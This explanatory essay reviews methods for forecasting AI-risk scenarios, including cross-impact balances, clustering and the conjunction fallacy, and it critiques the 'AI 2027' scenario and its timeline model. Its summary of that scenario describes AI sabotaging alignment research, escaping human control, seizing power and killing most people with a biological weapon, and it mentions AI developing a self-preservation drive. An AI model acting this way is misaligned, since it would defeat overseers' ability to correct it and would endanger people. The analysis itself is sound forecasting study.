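Readers mostly complained that the splits missed what mattered to them. Two thought it mattered little or not at all whether an AI system understands existential catastrophe. They wanted to know how fast AI would improve, whether current alignment methods would keep working, and whether governments would take the risk seriously or agree to a ban. Another reader thought that misaligned superintelligence and specialized AI systems should be treated separately. The team replied that "AI" also covers simple programs, such as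 a missile-warning system that triggers a nuclear attack by mistake, and that any tree meant for everyone would contain parts that some people found essential and others meaningless.

Readers' questions are also harder to fit into the tree than the team's. For example, a treaty banning advanced AI would affect the probability of several cases and the risk within them. A reader who thinks such a treaty would be decisive can still enter their views, but they have to average over futures with and without it at every step. The website will show their total but not the main reason for it, so the tree may be a poor guide to why two people disagree, even if it covers everything.

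One participant had a more basic objection, which began with an earlier version of the tree. That version started from "dangerous AI occurs" and had about a dozen nodes on what AI systems can do but only two on the world around them. The participant sorted the nodes by the kind of claim each contained and concluded that many were definitions presented as facts. For instance, whether indifference to people counts as misalignment depends on how the word is defined. Two people could expect exactly the same behavior from AI and still put the probability of misalignment at 60% and 10%. This problem kept the MTAIR team from asking experts for numbers.

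The participant built a separate tree that starts with the world and treats AI as one of several things that could make it more dangerous. Doom here requires that dangerous conditions can change, that AI can change them, and that they get worse faster than society can correct them. The participant's estimate is the product of these three probabilities. The first two are close to certain, because by these definitions harmful AI already exists, for example in recommendation algorithms that damage social trust. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the third.

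This tree is better than the team's at handling the kind of gradual damage Vredenburgh describes, but it also changes the meaning of doom. The participant removed the requirement that the damage pass a point of no return, because any such point would be open to dispute. Without that requirement, a decade in which conditions worsened faster than anyone could repair them might count as doom even if society later recovered. A probability from this tree isn't directly comparable with one from the team's tree, which is about a catastrophe within a fixed period.

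## Grouping many combinations into a few clusters

Five or six cases are few enough to weigh one at a time, but a detailed model has far more outcomes. A model with 14 nodes and three possible answers to each has 3¹⁴, or 4,782,969, possible outcomes. Spending a minute on each would take about nine years of nonstop work.

One way around this is to look at each node separately. Katzke (2024), in an essay on scenario planning for the AI risk research group Convergence Analysis, cites Hua and Belfield's study of how well EU competition law would work as AI develops. Their variables allowed 486 combinations, so they mostly assessed the law against one variable at a time. This misses interactions between variables. Someone might generally prefer AGI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, but prefer five if alignment turns out to be easy. To account for interactions, an analyst has to reduce the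 number of outcomes instead.

### Striking out pairs that cannot coexist

*Morphological analysis* starts from a grid of nodes and their possible answers. The analyst checks every pair of answers to different nodes and strikes out the pairs that can't both be true. The analyst then keeps only the outcomes that contain none of those pairs.

An analyst might start with three nodes. AI may stay about as capable as it is now, become moderately more capable, or reach human level and beyond. The change may be slow, take a few years, or come in a leap within days. The technology may end up with everyone, with several companies, or with a single laboratory. That makes 27 outcomes. AI that stays about as capable as it is now can't also leap to superintelligence, so the analyst strikes out that pair, which removes three outcomes. The analyst may also decide that a leap within days would leave the technology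 in one laboratory and not with everyone. Striking out "within days" with "everyone" removes two more, leaving 22.

In larger models, each judgment removes many more outcomes. A model with fourteen nodes and three answers per node has 819 pairs of answers to check, and striking out one pair removes 531,441 outcomes. Striking out a tenth of the pairs at random would leave about 180 outcomes on average.

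The first pair in the example is contradictory by definition, but ruling out the second depends on a theory about how AI will spread. If that theory is wrong, the analyst has discarded half a million possible futures without examining any of them. Checking pairs also misses conflicts among three or more answers. For example, a government might be able to afford any two of three large projects but not all three. The method also gives no probabilities, so an outcome that survives may still be extremely unlikely.

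### Cross-impact balances

Most answers make each other more or less likely rather than ruling each other out. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed *cross-impact balances* in 2001 to account for these influences, and published a full account of the method in 2006. Experts score how strongly each answer promotes or hinders each answer to the other nodes, often on a scale from −3 to +3. The method then keeps the outcomes whose answers support one another.

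Suppose the nodes are whether developers are racing, whether regulation is strict or loose, and whether safety work is careful or careless. The table shows how each answer on the left affects the answers along the top.

| | Race | Strict regulation | Careful safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | | −2 | −2 |
| Strict regulation | −2 | | +1 |
| Careful safety work | 0 | −1 | |

Opposite answers have opposite effects, so the absence of a race adds 2 to the score for strict regulation. Any points against strict regulation count equally for loose regulation. The −1 is based on the assumption that careful work prevents the accidents that make people demand regulation.

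To test an outcome, the analyst adds up the scores for each possible answer:

score of an answer = the sum of the effects on it of the outcome's answers to all the other nodes

An outcome is *consistent* if, at every node, no other answer has a higher score than the one it contains.

A race with strict regulation and careless safety work is an inconsistent outcome. Strict regulation gets −2 from the race and +1 from the careless work, for a total of −1, so loose regulation gets +1 and fits better. Strict regulation also counts against the race, which leaves careless work as the only answer that fits. Two of the eight possible outcomes are consistent: a race with loose regulation and careless work, and no race with strict regulation and careful work. Morphological analysis would have kept all eight, because no pair of answers is impossible.

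*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) gives a larger example, in which five people influence one another's opinions. Each can agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 243 combinations, but only two are consistent. Everybody is indifferent in one, while in the other Nancy and Max agree and Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, though neither influences the other directly. The method can therefore reveal indirect links that nobody entered.

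The results can depend heavily on a few scores. In the race example, suppose careful work reduced the pressure for strict regulation by 3 instead of 1, and careless work increased it by 3. None of the eight outcomes would then be consistent, because a consistent combination must be able to last and each of these would lead to another. Careless work would bring strict regulation, which would end the race and lead to careful work. Regulation would then loosen and the race would resume.

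An analyst can start from an inconsistent outcome, switch the answers that don't fit, and repeat until nothing changes. The number of starting points that lead to a consistent outcome is called its weight. A weight is not a probability, because it depends on the rule for switching answers. With the original scores, if the analyst switches every ill-fitting answer at once, two of the eight starting points lead to each consistent outcome and the other four never settle. If the analyst switches only the worst-fitting answer each time, four lead to each. As Weimer-Jehle notes, the switching rule can change the weights but not which outcomes are consistent.

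The method also requires a lot of scores. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) applies it to Germany's energy transition, and its 15 nodes with three answers each require 1,890 scores. A language model playing a panel of five experts gave the scores and rated its confidence in each. A program then varied the scores at random, more widely where confidence was low, and simulated many paths from 2025 to 2050. This helps show which results depend on doubtful scores, but five experts played by one model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. Ross and Ross warn that a consistent outcome doesn't necessarily make a coherent story.

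### Scenario discovery

In 2010, Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described *scenario discovery*, a method that works back from a result to the conditions that produce it. An analyst runs a computer model many times with different inputs, marks the runs that end in the result of interest, and searches for ranges of a few inputs that contain most of the marked runs. A common search method starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice from the range of one input, each time choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of marked runs among those left. The remaining ranges form a box, which is the scenario.

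Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs end in catastrophe. The search finds a box in which AGI needs little computing power and alignment takes more than ten years to solve. The box contains 150 runs, and 120 of them are catastrophes. Its *coverage*, the share of all catastrophes that it contains, is 60%. Its *density*, the share of its runs that are catastrophes, is 80%. Tighter limits might leave 60 runs, 57 of them catastrophes, which would raise the density to 95% but cut the coverage to 29%. The 80 catastrophes outside the first box may have different causes, so the analyst can set aside its runs and search again.

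Analysts often spread the inputs evenly over their ranges, whether or not all values are equally likely, so the share of runs in a box isn't its probability. The catastrophes in the first box make up 12% of all 1,000 runs. But if a forecaster thinks the inputs have only a 2% chance of falling inside that box, and the density stays at 80%, the box contributes 1.6 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

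Scenario discovery needs a model that can calculate the result, and few AI scenarios have one. The Bayesian network that uses 10,000 randomly drawn sets of inputs for each year would be suitable. A search could show which combinations of guesses produce the highest estimates of catastrophe.

### What counts as similar

*Statistical clustering* groups items that are close together by some measure of distance. In the most common method, *k-means*, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centers among the items, assigns each item to the nearest center, and moves each center to the average of its items. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

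The measure of distance determines what "close" means, and even a change of units can change the clusters. Take three imagined futures:

| Future | AGI arrives | Unemployment afterward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 10% |
| B | 2031 | 40% |
| C | 2045 | 12% |

If the analyst measures time in years and unemployment in percentage points, A is about 15 units from C and 30 from B, so A and C belong together. If time is in months, A is about 180 units from C and 32 from B, so A and B belong together. Analysts often avoid this dependence on units by rescaling every variable to have the same spread. But that treats typical differences in each variable as equally important, which they may not be. Including three measures of how hard developers are racing would also give the race three times the weight.

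When the answers are categories, the distance is often the number of nodes on which two outcomes differ. Clustering would then put two futures close together if they agreed on 13 of 14 nodes and differed only in whether humanity survives, though most people would call them opposites. A forecaster who wants to group futures that share consequences needs a distance that reflects them.

K-means also produces as many clusters as the analyst requests, even when the items have no natural groups. Getting four clusters is therefore not evidence that there are four kinds of future.

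### Four scenarios from a survey

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used morphological analysis and k-means to build scenarios for advanced AI from 14 nodes. These include how capable AI becomes, when it arrives, how fast it improves, who develops it, how hard countries and companies compete, and how well institutions govern it. Each node has three or four possible answers, called conditions. The paper gives the total as 47, but its appendix lists 46 for the 14 nodes, which fits the 15,116,544 combinations it reports.

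The researchers recruited people from universities, AI companies, defense and intelligence, and online forums about AI safety. They received 79 surveys rating how likely each condition was and 42 rating its impact on society and security. The call for participants, *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk*, asked people to rate individual conditions rather than whole scenarios. A fast takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence within days or less, had the highest average impact rating, at 88 out of 100. Advanced AI coming first from the United States, Europe or close allies had the highest average likelihood rating, at 78.

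Kilian and colleagues then paired the conditions and averaged each pair's ratings for impact and likelihood. For instance, human-level AI was rated 74 for impact and 51 for likelihood, and a competitive takeoff was rated 50 and 55, so the pair scored 62 and 53. They used k-means clustering to sort 1,120 such pairs into four groups, from the lowest scores to the highest. They matched each condition to a group and wrote a story around each group's conditions.

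| Scenario | Advanced AI arrives | What happens | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | After about 2062 | Countries turn inward and AI improves slowly | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | About 2042 to 2062 | Technology companies become more powerful than states | Change too fast for institutions to manage |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | About 2042 to 2062 | Capabilities emerge from many connected AI systems | Misaligned goals spreading through networks |
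| Emergence | Before 2042 | A secretive program in Asia achieves a fast takeoff during an arms race | AI that seeks power |

The researchers considered Emergence the least likely of the four scenarios but the one with the greatest impact. They wanted to explore a range of plausible futures, not predict one, and the scenarios may help planners do that. But the method gives little reason to think the conditions in each scenario would occur together.

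Averaging the likelihoods is the main problem. Respondents rated the likelihood of low capability, meaning AI that stays roughly at its 2022 level, at 27 and that of a fast takeoff at 45. The pair would therefore get 36, even though the definitions make it impossible. The probability of two outcomes happening together can't exceed that of the less likely one, but the average of their likelihoods is never below it. Averaging also doesn't account for any connection between the outcomes. A fast takeoff gets 44 when paired with advanced AI arriving in more than 40 years, and 43.5 when paired with it arriving within 20.

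The consistency check, which is the step in morphological analysis meant to remove impossible pairs, seems to have removed very few. The 46 conditions form 981 pairs across different nodes. Adding the appendix's three further conditions about superintelligence as another node brings the total to 1,119, almost exactly the number of pairs in the study. So the check probably removed only pairs of conditions from the same node.

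The clustering then grouped pairs with similar ratings, whether or not they shared causes. This may explain why Emergence takes place in Asia while the other three scenarios center on the West. Respondents thought a Western origin was more likely, but rated its impact at 20, compared with 66 for Asia and the Pacific. An Asian origin may have been grouped with a fast takeoff and an arms race because respondents found all three alarming, not because they thought one would lead to another.

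Kilian and colleagues also examined the correlations between ratings and found two broad groups of conditions. One leaned toward slow progress and widely distributed AI, the other toward a fast takeoff and centralized control. These correlations come closer to showing which conditions people think go together. But they can also reflect how people answer surveys, since someone who rates everything high will make unrelated conditions look connected. The final scenarios don't always follow the correlations. Kilian and colleagues say that their Accelerating Change scenario includes several conditions that are negatively correlated with its main ones, and they present this as a source of unusual combinations.

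### Clusters of opinions and clusters of worlds

In an essay for Convergence Analysis, Katzke credits the study with reducing many variables to a manageable number of scenarios. But Katzke argues that the four scenarios describe clusters of expert forecasts, so they can only predict the future as well as those forecasts do. Even calling them clusters of forecasts may be too generous, because k-means grouped pairs of conditions by their average ratings, not the experts or their complete forecasts.

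*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides a clearer example of a cluster of opinions. Field asked 111 people who work on or study AI how far they agreed with nine statements. Those who thought future AI systems would be tools without their own goals also tended to think that people could always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophic risks. Field calls these two worldviews, but counted a correlation of 0.25 as enough to link two beliefs, which means many people could hold a mix of both views.

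Outcomes need not cluster the way opinions do. An AI system could have no goals of its own and still be almost impossible to turn off because hospitals and power grids depend on it. Opinions are also shaped by things unrelated to the future, such as what people have read and whom they work with. In the survey, the least worried people knew the least about AI safety concepts. If a shared education leads people to believe two things will happen, those beliefs will be correlated even if the events are unrelated.

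A reader of Katzke's essay replied that clusters might still predict better than the experts' direct forecasts. Experts may disagree about the present state of the world but largely agree on what would follow from each possible state. For example, they may disagree about whether current methods can scale up to AGI, but agree that AGI is plausibly five to ten years away if they can and perhaps decades away if they can't. An analyst could build one scenario around each possibility and work out the probabilities later.

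Scenarios become useful when someone has better evidence than the experts about which scenario is true. In an invented example, all experts agree that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 if current methods are enough and a 10% chance if they aren't. Half of the experts are 90% sure that current methods are enough, and the other half think there is only a 10% chance. Their direct forecasts are 73% and 17%, which average 45%. Building two scenarios and giving each the experts' average probability, 50%, also gives 45%, so the scenarios are no more accurate at this point. If better evidence then shows that current methods are enough, the scenario forecast rises to 80%, while the average of the old direct forecasts is still 45%.

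Katzke agreed in principle but doubted that experts agree on enough of the dynamics. Fourteen nodes make 91 pairs, and experts might have to agree on how the nodes in each pair affect each other. Answers to surveys about AI also change with the wording of the question, and answers to questions about dynamics may too.

Asking experts for both kinds of forecast would give the most direct evidence. If the reader is right, experts should disagree less when told to assume a particular state of the world. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the US economy, first overall and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together, but their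 forecasts assuming rapid progress were further apart. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from differing views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than of how fast AI would progress.

This counts against the reader's argument as it applies to economic effects, but it is less relevant to the reader's own example, when AGI will arrive. On extinction risk, the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees also suggest disagreement about dynamics, since the experts and the superforecasters moved their estimates in opposite directions when they assumed no aligned AGI by 2070.

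Events can also test whether a cluster describes a possible world. If it does, learning that one part has come true or failed should change the probability of the others. By late 2026, AI systems had become far more capable than those of 2022, so the low-capability condition in Balancing Act has failed. If that scenario were a real cluster of worlds, its other conditions, such as countries turning inward and misuse being the main danger, should now be less likely. But the study gives no reason to expect this, because it did not collect estimates of how likely one condition would be if another had failed.

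## What one detailed scenario can and cannot show

Adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more probable because, by the chain rule, each added detail multiplies the scenario's probability by a number no greater than 1. A future in which spies steal a leading AI model and people later lose control of AI can't be more likely than a future in which people lose control of AI, with or without a theft. But the longer version often sounds more likely, because the theft helps explain how people could lose control.

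Amos Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the *conjunction fallacy* in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then had to choose the more probable of two statements: that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second statement cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

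Professional forecasters were also susceptible. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them working analysts, about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

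Some critics say that people in the Linda experiment take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That can't explain the second result, because each forecaster saw only one version, which also means that no individual forecaster was inconsistent. The people asked only about a suspension may not have thought of an invasion of Poland, much as people underestimate "death from an accident" until someone lists the kinds of accident. A detailed story can therefore give someone a good reason to raise an estimate. But a forecaster who then gives a 0.47% chance to an invasion followed by a suspension must give at least the same chance to a suspension from any cause.

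Philip Tetlock found that working through a set of scenarios can also inflate the total probability experts assign to them. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking experts to do this for the futures of Canada and Japan. Exactly one of the possible futures had to occur, so their probabilities should have added up to 1, but after the exercise some experts' probabilities added up to well over 1. The effect was stronger among the "foxes", who draw on many ideas and were usually the better forecasters, than among the "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Foxes could more easily imagine how each future might come about.

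Scaling probabilities back down to total 100% only partly corrects the effect of a vivid story. Suppose three futures are equally likely, and a forecaster reads a vivid story about one of them and raises its probability from 33% to 50%. Scaling the new total of 117% down to 100% leaves that future at 43% and the other two at 29% each, though the story contained no evidence.

### AI 2027

The best-known detailed scenario about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its AI systems become good at programming and then at AI research, which speeds up the development of their successors. In early 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model. By the end of that year the company is reaching superintelligence, AI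 that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, development continues, AI systems gradually take control of nearly everything, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI, and the new systems turn out to be aligned.

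The team wrote the story one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a more engaging style. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

A reader could take the story as a prediction of these exact events, as the most likely single path, or as one representative of a cluster of similar futures. As a prediction of exact events, it is almost certainly wrong, and the team knew that. Eli Lifland, one of its main writers, says in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety, that the team made itself choose specific goals for the AI, though it gave them perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. If the year has a 20% chance, the goals 15%, and ten further details 50% each, the complete story has a 0.003% chance. Any other story with as much detail would have a similarly tiny chance,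 so the figure is little help in judging whether this one was a good choice.

The most likely path can also be a poor guide to what will happen. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who always picks the most likely next step would describe three years without a strange event, even though the chance of at least one in that time is 67%. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more surprises, though each one would have given critics something else to object to.

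A story that always picks the most likely next step can also move too fast, as one commenter pointed out. Suppose a result takes five steps, each with a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking nine. The most likely single path has no delays and takes 15 months, but its probability is only 8%. Two delays can occur in ten ways, so the most likely total is 27 months, which has a probability of 35% and is also the median.

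The team's own descriptions fit the cluster reading best, though not perfectly. The website calls the scenario a "best guess" and gives predictive accuracy as the goal, but also calls it "one of many possible futures". In his launch post, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo hopes the story will "rhyme with reality". Lifland says the team tried to choose the most likely answer on the main points, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, and then had to fill in details it knew were unlikely.

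The story can represent other possible futures, but it is faster than a typical one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggests thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly that AI develops faster in it than in 80% of the futures the team expected.

### Why 2027

The *mode* of a forecast is the most likely date, while the *median* is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029. The mode often comes before the median in AGI forecasts, because AGI could arrive decades later than expected but only a few years earlier.

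When the project began in 2024, Kokotajlo's median was 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028, and other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still the single year Kokotajlo thought most likely, and because moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of work. Lifland has said the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than a compromise among the team.

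One critic found it a bit disingenuous to choose a year earlier than every main author's median, and worried that people would dismiss the whole warning if 2027 passed without the predicted events. Lifland answered that a mode is a fair choice if it isn't at either extreme of the forecast and the authors are open about it. Another participant argued that people should hear about a serious risk that could come soon, even if the chance of that is below 50%.

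The team disclosed the difference in a footnote, but many readers missed it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their forecasts changed gradually. The changes looked more dramatic in press coverage that compared the mode of 2027 with later medians. In November 2025 the team added a note about this to the top of the website.

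Comparing the forecasts also requires care because the milestones changed. An *automated coder* is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI so good at research that a company would choose it alone over the best human researchers working without AI. The table shows some of Kokotajlo's forecasts.

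| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AGI | Median 2027 |
| April 2025 | Rapid self-improvement by AI | Median 2028, mode 2027 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the April change. The larger November change came mainly from a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.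 Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

### The model behind the date

*AI 2027* came with several research supplements, including a computer model of when AI would outperform human programmers. In June 2025 a pseudonymous computational physicist published a critique of that model. It is the most detailed technical criticism of *AI 2027*, but it covers only that model, not the whole scenario.

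Part of the model extrapolates METR's measurements of *time horizons*. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the system can complete at a given success rate. The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. The team gave about 40% of the weight to exponential growth with a constant doubling time, and about 40% to faster growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

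At the team's central estimate, the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The time needed for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

As n grows, this approaches 45 months but never exceeds it. On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, regardless of where it starts or how high the bar for a superhuman programmer is. One reader reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

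The physicist also objected that the model treated the 10% as certain, though it was one of the most influential numbers. The arguments for this curve were weak. One was that going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks might be harder than going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks. Another was that time horizons had recently been doubling faster, but the evidence for that was only a few data points.

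Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, removed one argument and changed the model to allow for uncertainty about the 10%. The team maintained that the critique did not undermine its main conclusion that superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility. It considered its forecast the best available and challenged others to produce a better one. Lifland later said that the corrections might move the team's median significantly.

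The criticism of the curve was largely right, and the team's later work supports it. The team introduced a new model in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) then said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that using time horizons to forecast when an automated coder will arrive had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, and experts disagree about how quickly the trend should accelerate. The team added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

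The effect on the story is smaller, because the team didn't derive the story from the model. Kokotajlo says they developed the two in parallel. The date of 2027 originally came from his median estimate, which rested on arguments about training AI to carry out long tasks and on a crude version of the later model. The team mostly used the finished model as a check, and says it would have rewritten the story if the results had made 2027 implausible. But a model that predicts an early date from almost any starting point is a weak check. Without that check, the date depended mainly on Kokotajlo's judgment, which might still have been good.

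### Checking the scenario against events

In February 2026 the team compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. For example, as predicted, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants but struggled to attract many users.

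| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a standard programming benchmark, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | By October 2025 |

An average over measures like these can hide the one that matters most. In the scenario, everything after 2026 depends on AI speeding up AI research. A critic pointed out that, by the team's own estimate, this speedup was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that time. The 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction, and a company can build data centers on schedule without AI contributing much to research.

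By November the position had reversed. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI is accelerating progress five months ahead of the scenario. This surprised the team, whose most aggressive model in August had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November at less than 4%. On this measure, the team's April 2025 story was closer to the truth than its August probability forecast. One such success could be luck, but it shows that the story's central mechanism was realistic.

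According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review found the scenario largely correct about AI companies' revenue, electricity use, data center spending, and programming and hacking abilities, but badly wrong about social, economic and regulatory effects. An independent tracker that divides the scenario into 66 testable hypotheses had until recently put progress at about 70% of the projected rate.

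A score of 70% or 75% is also hard to interpret without other forecasts to compare it with. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked other forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. A scenario that was somewhat too fast may therefore have been closer to what happened than most of the alternatives.

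Some details could turn out to be wrong without changing much of the rest of the story. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads its competitors by three to nine months. In a discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one of the scenario's authors wrote that the race now looked closer than expected, though a single clear leader was still a reasonable guess. Without that lead, AI would still speed up research, but the slowdown ending would be less likely because the company would have less time to spend on safety.

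The scenario's correct predictions so far are better evidence for rapid AI progress than for its ending. Kokotajlo has said the scenario follows fairly ordinary trends for about two years before AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Someone who expected the same progress up to 2026 and then a plateau would have made many of the same predictions. If the evidence fits both views equally well, it doesn't change their relative odds. The defining events of the cluster, such as AI acquiring its own goals and escaping human control, come later in the scenario.

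### What a detailed scenario is good for

Writing out a complete story can reveal a missing step. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how the team wrote a later scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before AI can outperform human programmers. While writing it, they realized that a reliable agreement would need technology for each country to check the other's compliance, and that much of it didn't exist yet. They added an emergency program to the scenario to develop this technology, and also changed their real policy priorities. Someone who had only estimated the probability of a treaty might never have noticed the problem.

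The team calls this kind of test *scenario scrutiny*. A policy's advocate has to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each stage what would happen next and whether everyone is following their incentives. "Beat China to AGI", for example, doesn't specify what the United States would do with a one-year lead, so the writer has to decide. The country might attack Chinese computers, sell China access, or enjoy the economic growth while China catches up.

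Another example is a law that would make AI companies liable for the harm their systems cause. In the scenario's 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that may be misaligned and a Chinese competitor two months behind. Liability might have prevented some reckless product launches earlier, but it would do little about the decision OpenBrain now faces. The team acknowledges that liability could still help with other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI, and that a policy can be worthwhile even if it solves only part of the problem. To assess a modest policy, the team suggests looking for a story in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how likely that story is and how much the writer had to distort events to reach it.

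Passing the test is not enough to justify a policy, because even the worst policy would probably work in some story. The team compares a scenario to the blueprint a construction firm submits when bidding for a contract. The blueprint helps the client reject unrealistic bids but doesn't show that the firm deserves the job. The team also warns that scenarios don't show which parts their writers are confident about, and that people may become too attached to one scenario because they find it easy to imagine. It recommends policies that would work in many plausible futures. The UK's Government Office for Science takes a similar approach in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which provides five scenarios for testing policies. The office expects the real future to contain elements of each.

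A detailed scenario also makes it easier for critics to say exactly where they disagree. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts the step in the team's latest forecast from AI that outperforms people at AI research to AI that outperforms them at nearly everything. He finds it plausible, though he hasn't settled on a view, that progress in other fields depends on collecting data that researchers can't get just by being cleverer. METR's report covers only the automation of AI research, so it provides no evidence about this step. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

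This is much more useful than calling the scenario implausible, because it suggests what evidence to look for. Tadepalli's doubt would look justified if AI systems became superhuman at AI research but improved slowly in fields where data is scarce, and much weaker if they improved just as quickly in those fields.

### When one story fails

Refuting a detail lowers the probability of a cluster only if the detail is more common inside the cluster than outside it. If C is the cluster and D the detail, the probability of the cluster once someone has ruled out the detail is

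P(C given not D) = P(C) × P(not D given C) ÷ P(not D)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that misaligned AI will take control from humanity. The table uses invented figures to show what would happen to that estimate if the forecaster learned that one of three details would never occur.

| Detail ruled out | Frequency if AI takes control | Frequency if it doesn't | New chance that AI takes control |
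|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills most people with a biological weapon | 10% | 0% | 18% |
| China steals a leading American model | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people at AI research | 90% | 30% | 3% |

Ruling out the biological weapon barely changes the risk in this example, even though it is the most dramatic part of the race ending and critics may find it the easiest part to attack. An AI that controlled everything could still harm people in many other ways. Ruling out AI that can do AI research would remove most of the risk, because nearly all the routes in the example depend on it.

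Doubt about a necessary step lowers a cluster's probability but doesn't reduce it to zero. If the step has a 30% chance, the cluster's probability can be at most 30%. Tadepalli's doubts, for example, count heavily against a takeover that requires AI to surpass people in nearly every field by the end of 2027. They count less against one in 2035, and they don't rule out a catastrophe caused by large numbers of less capable systems.

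In *The Crux List*, a long set of questions on which people disagree about AI risk, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether those who warn of danger, or claim that AI is safe, have to provide a particular scenario. If they do, he asks whether others may reject it by doubting any one step, or conclude that things will go the opposite way if the scenario doesn't happen. He doesn't answer these questions in the list.

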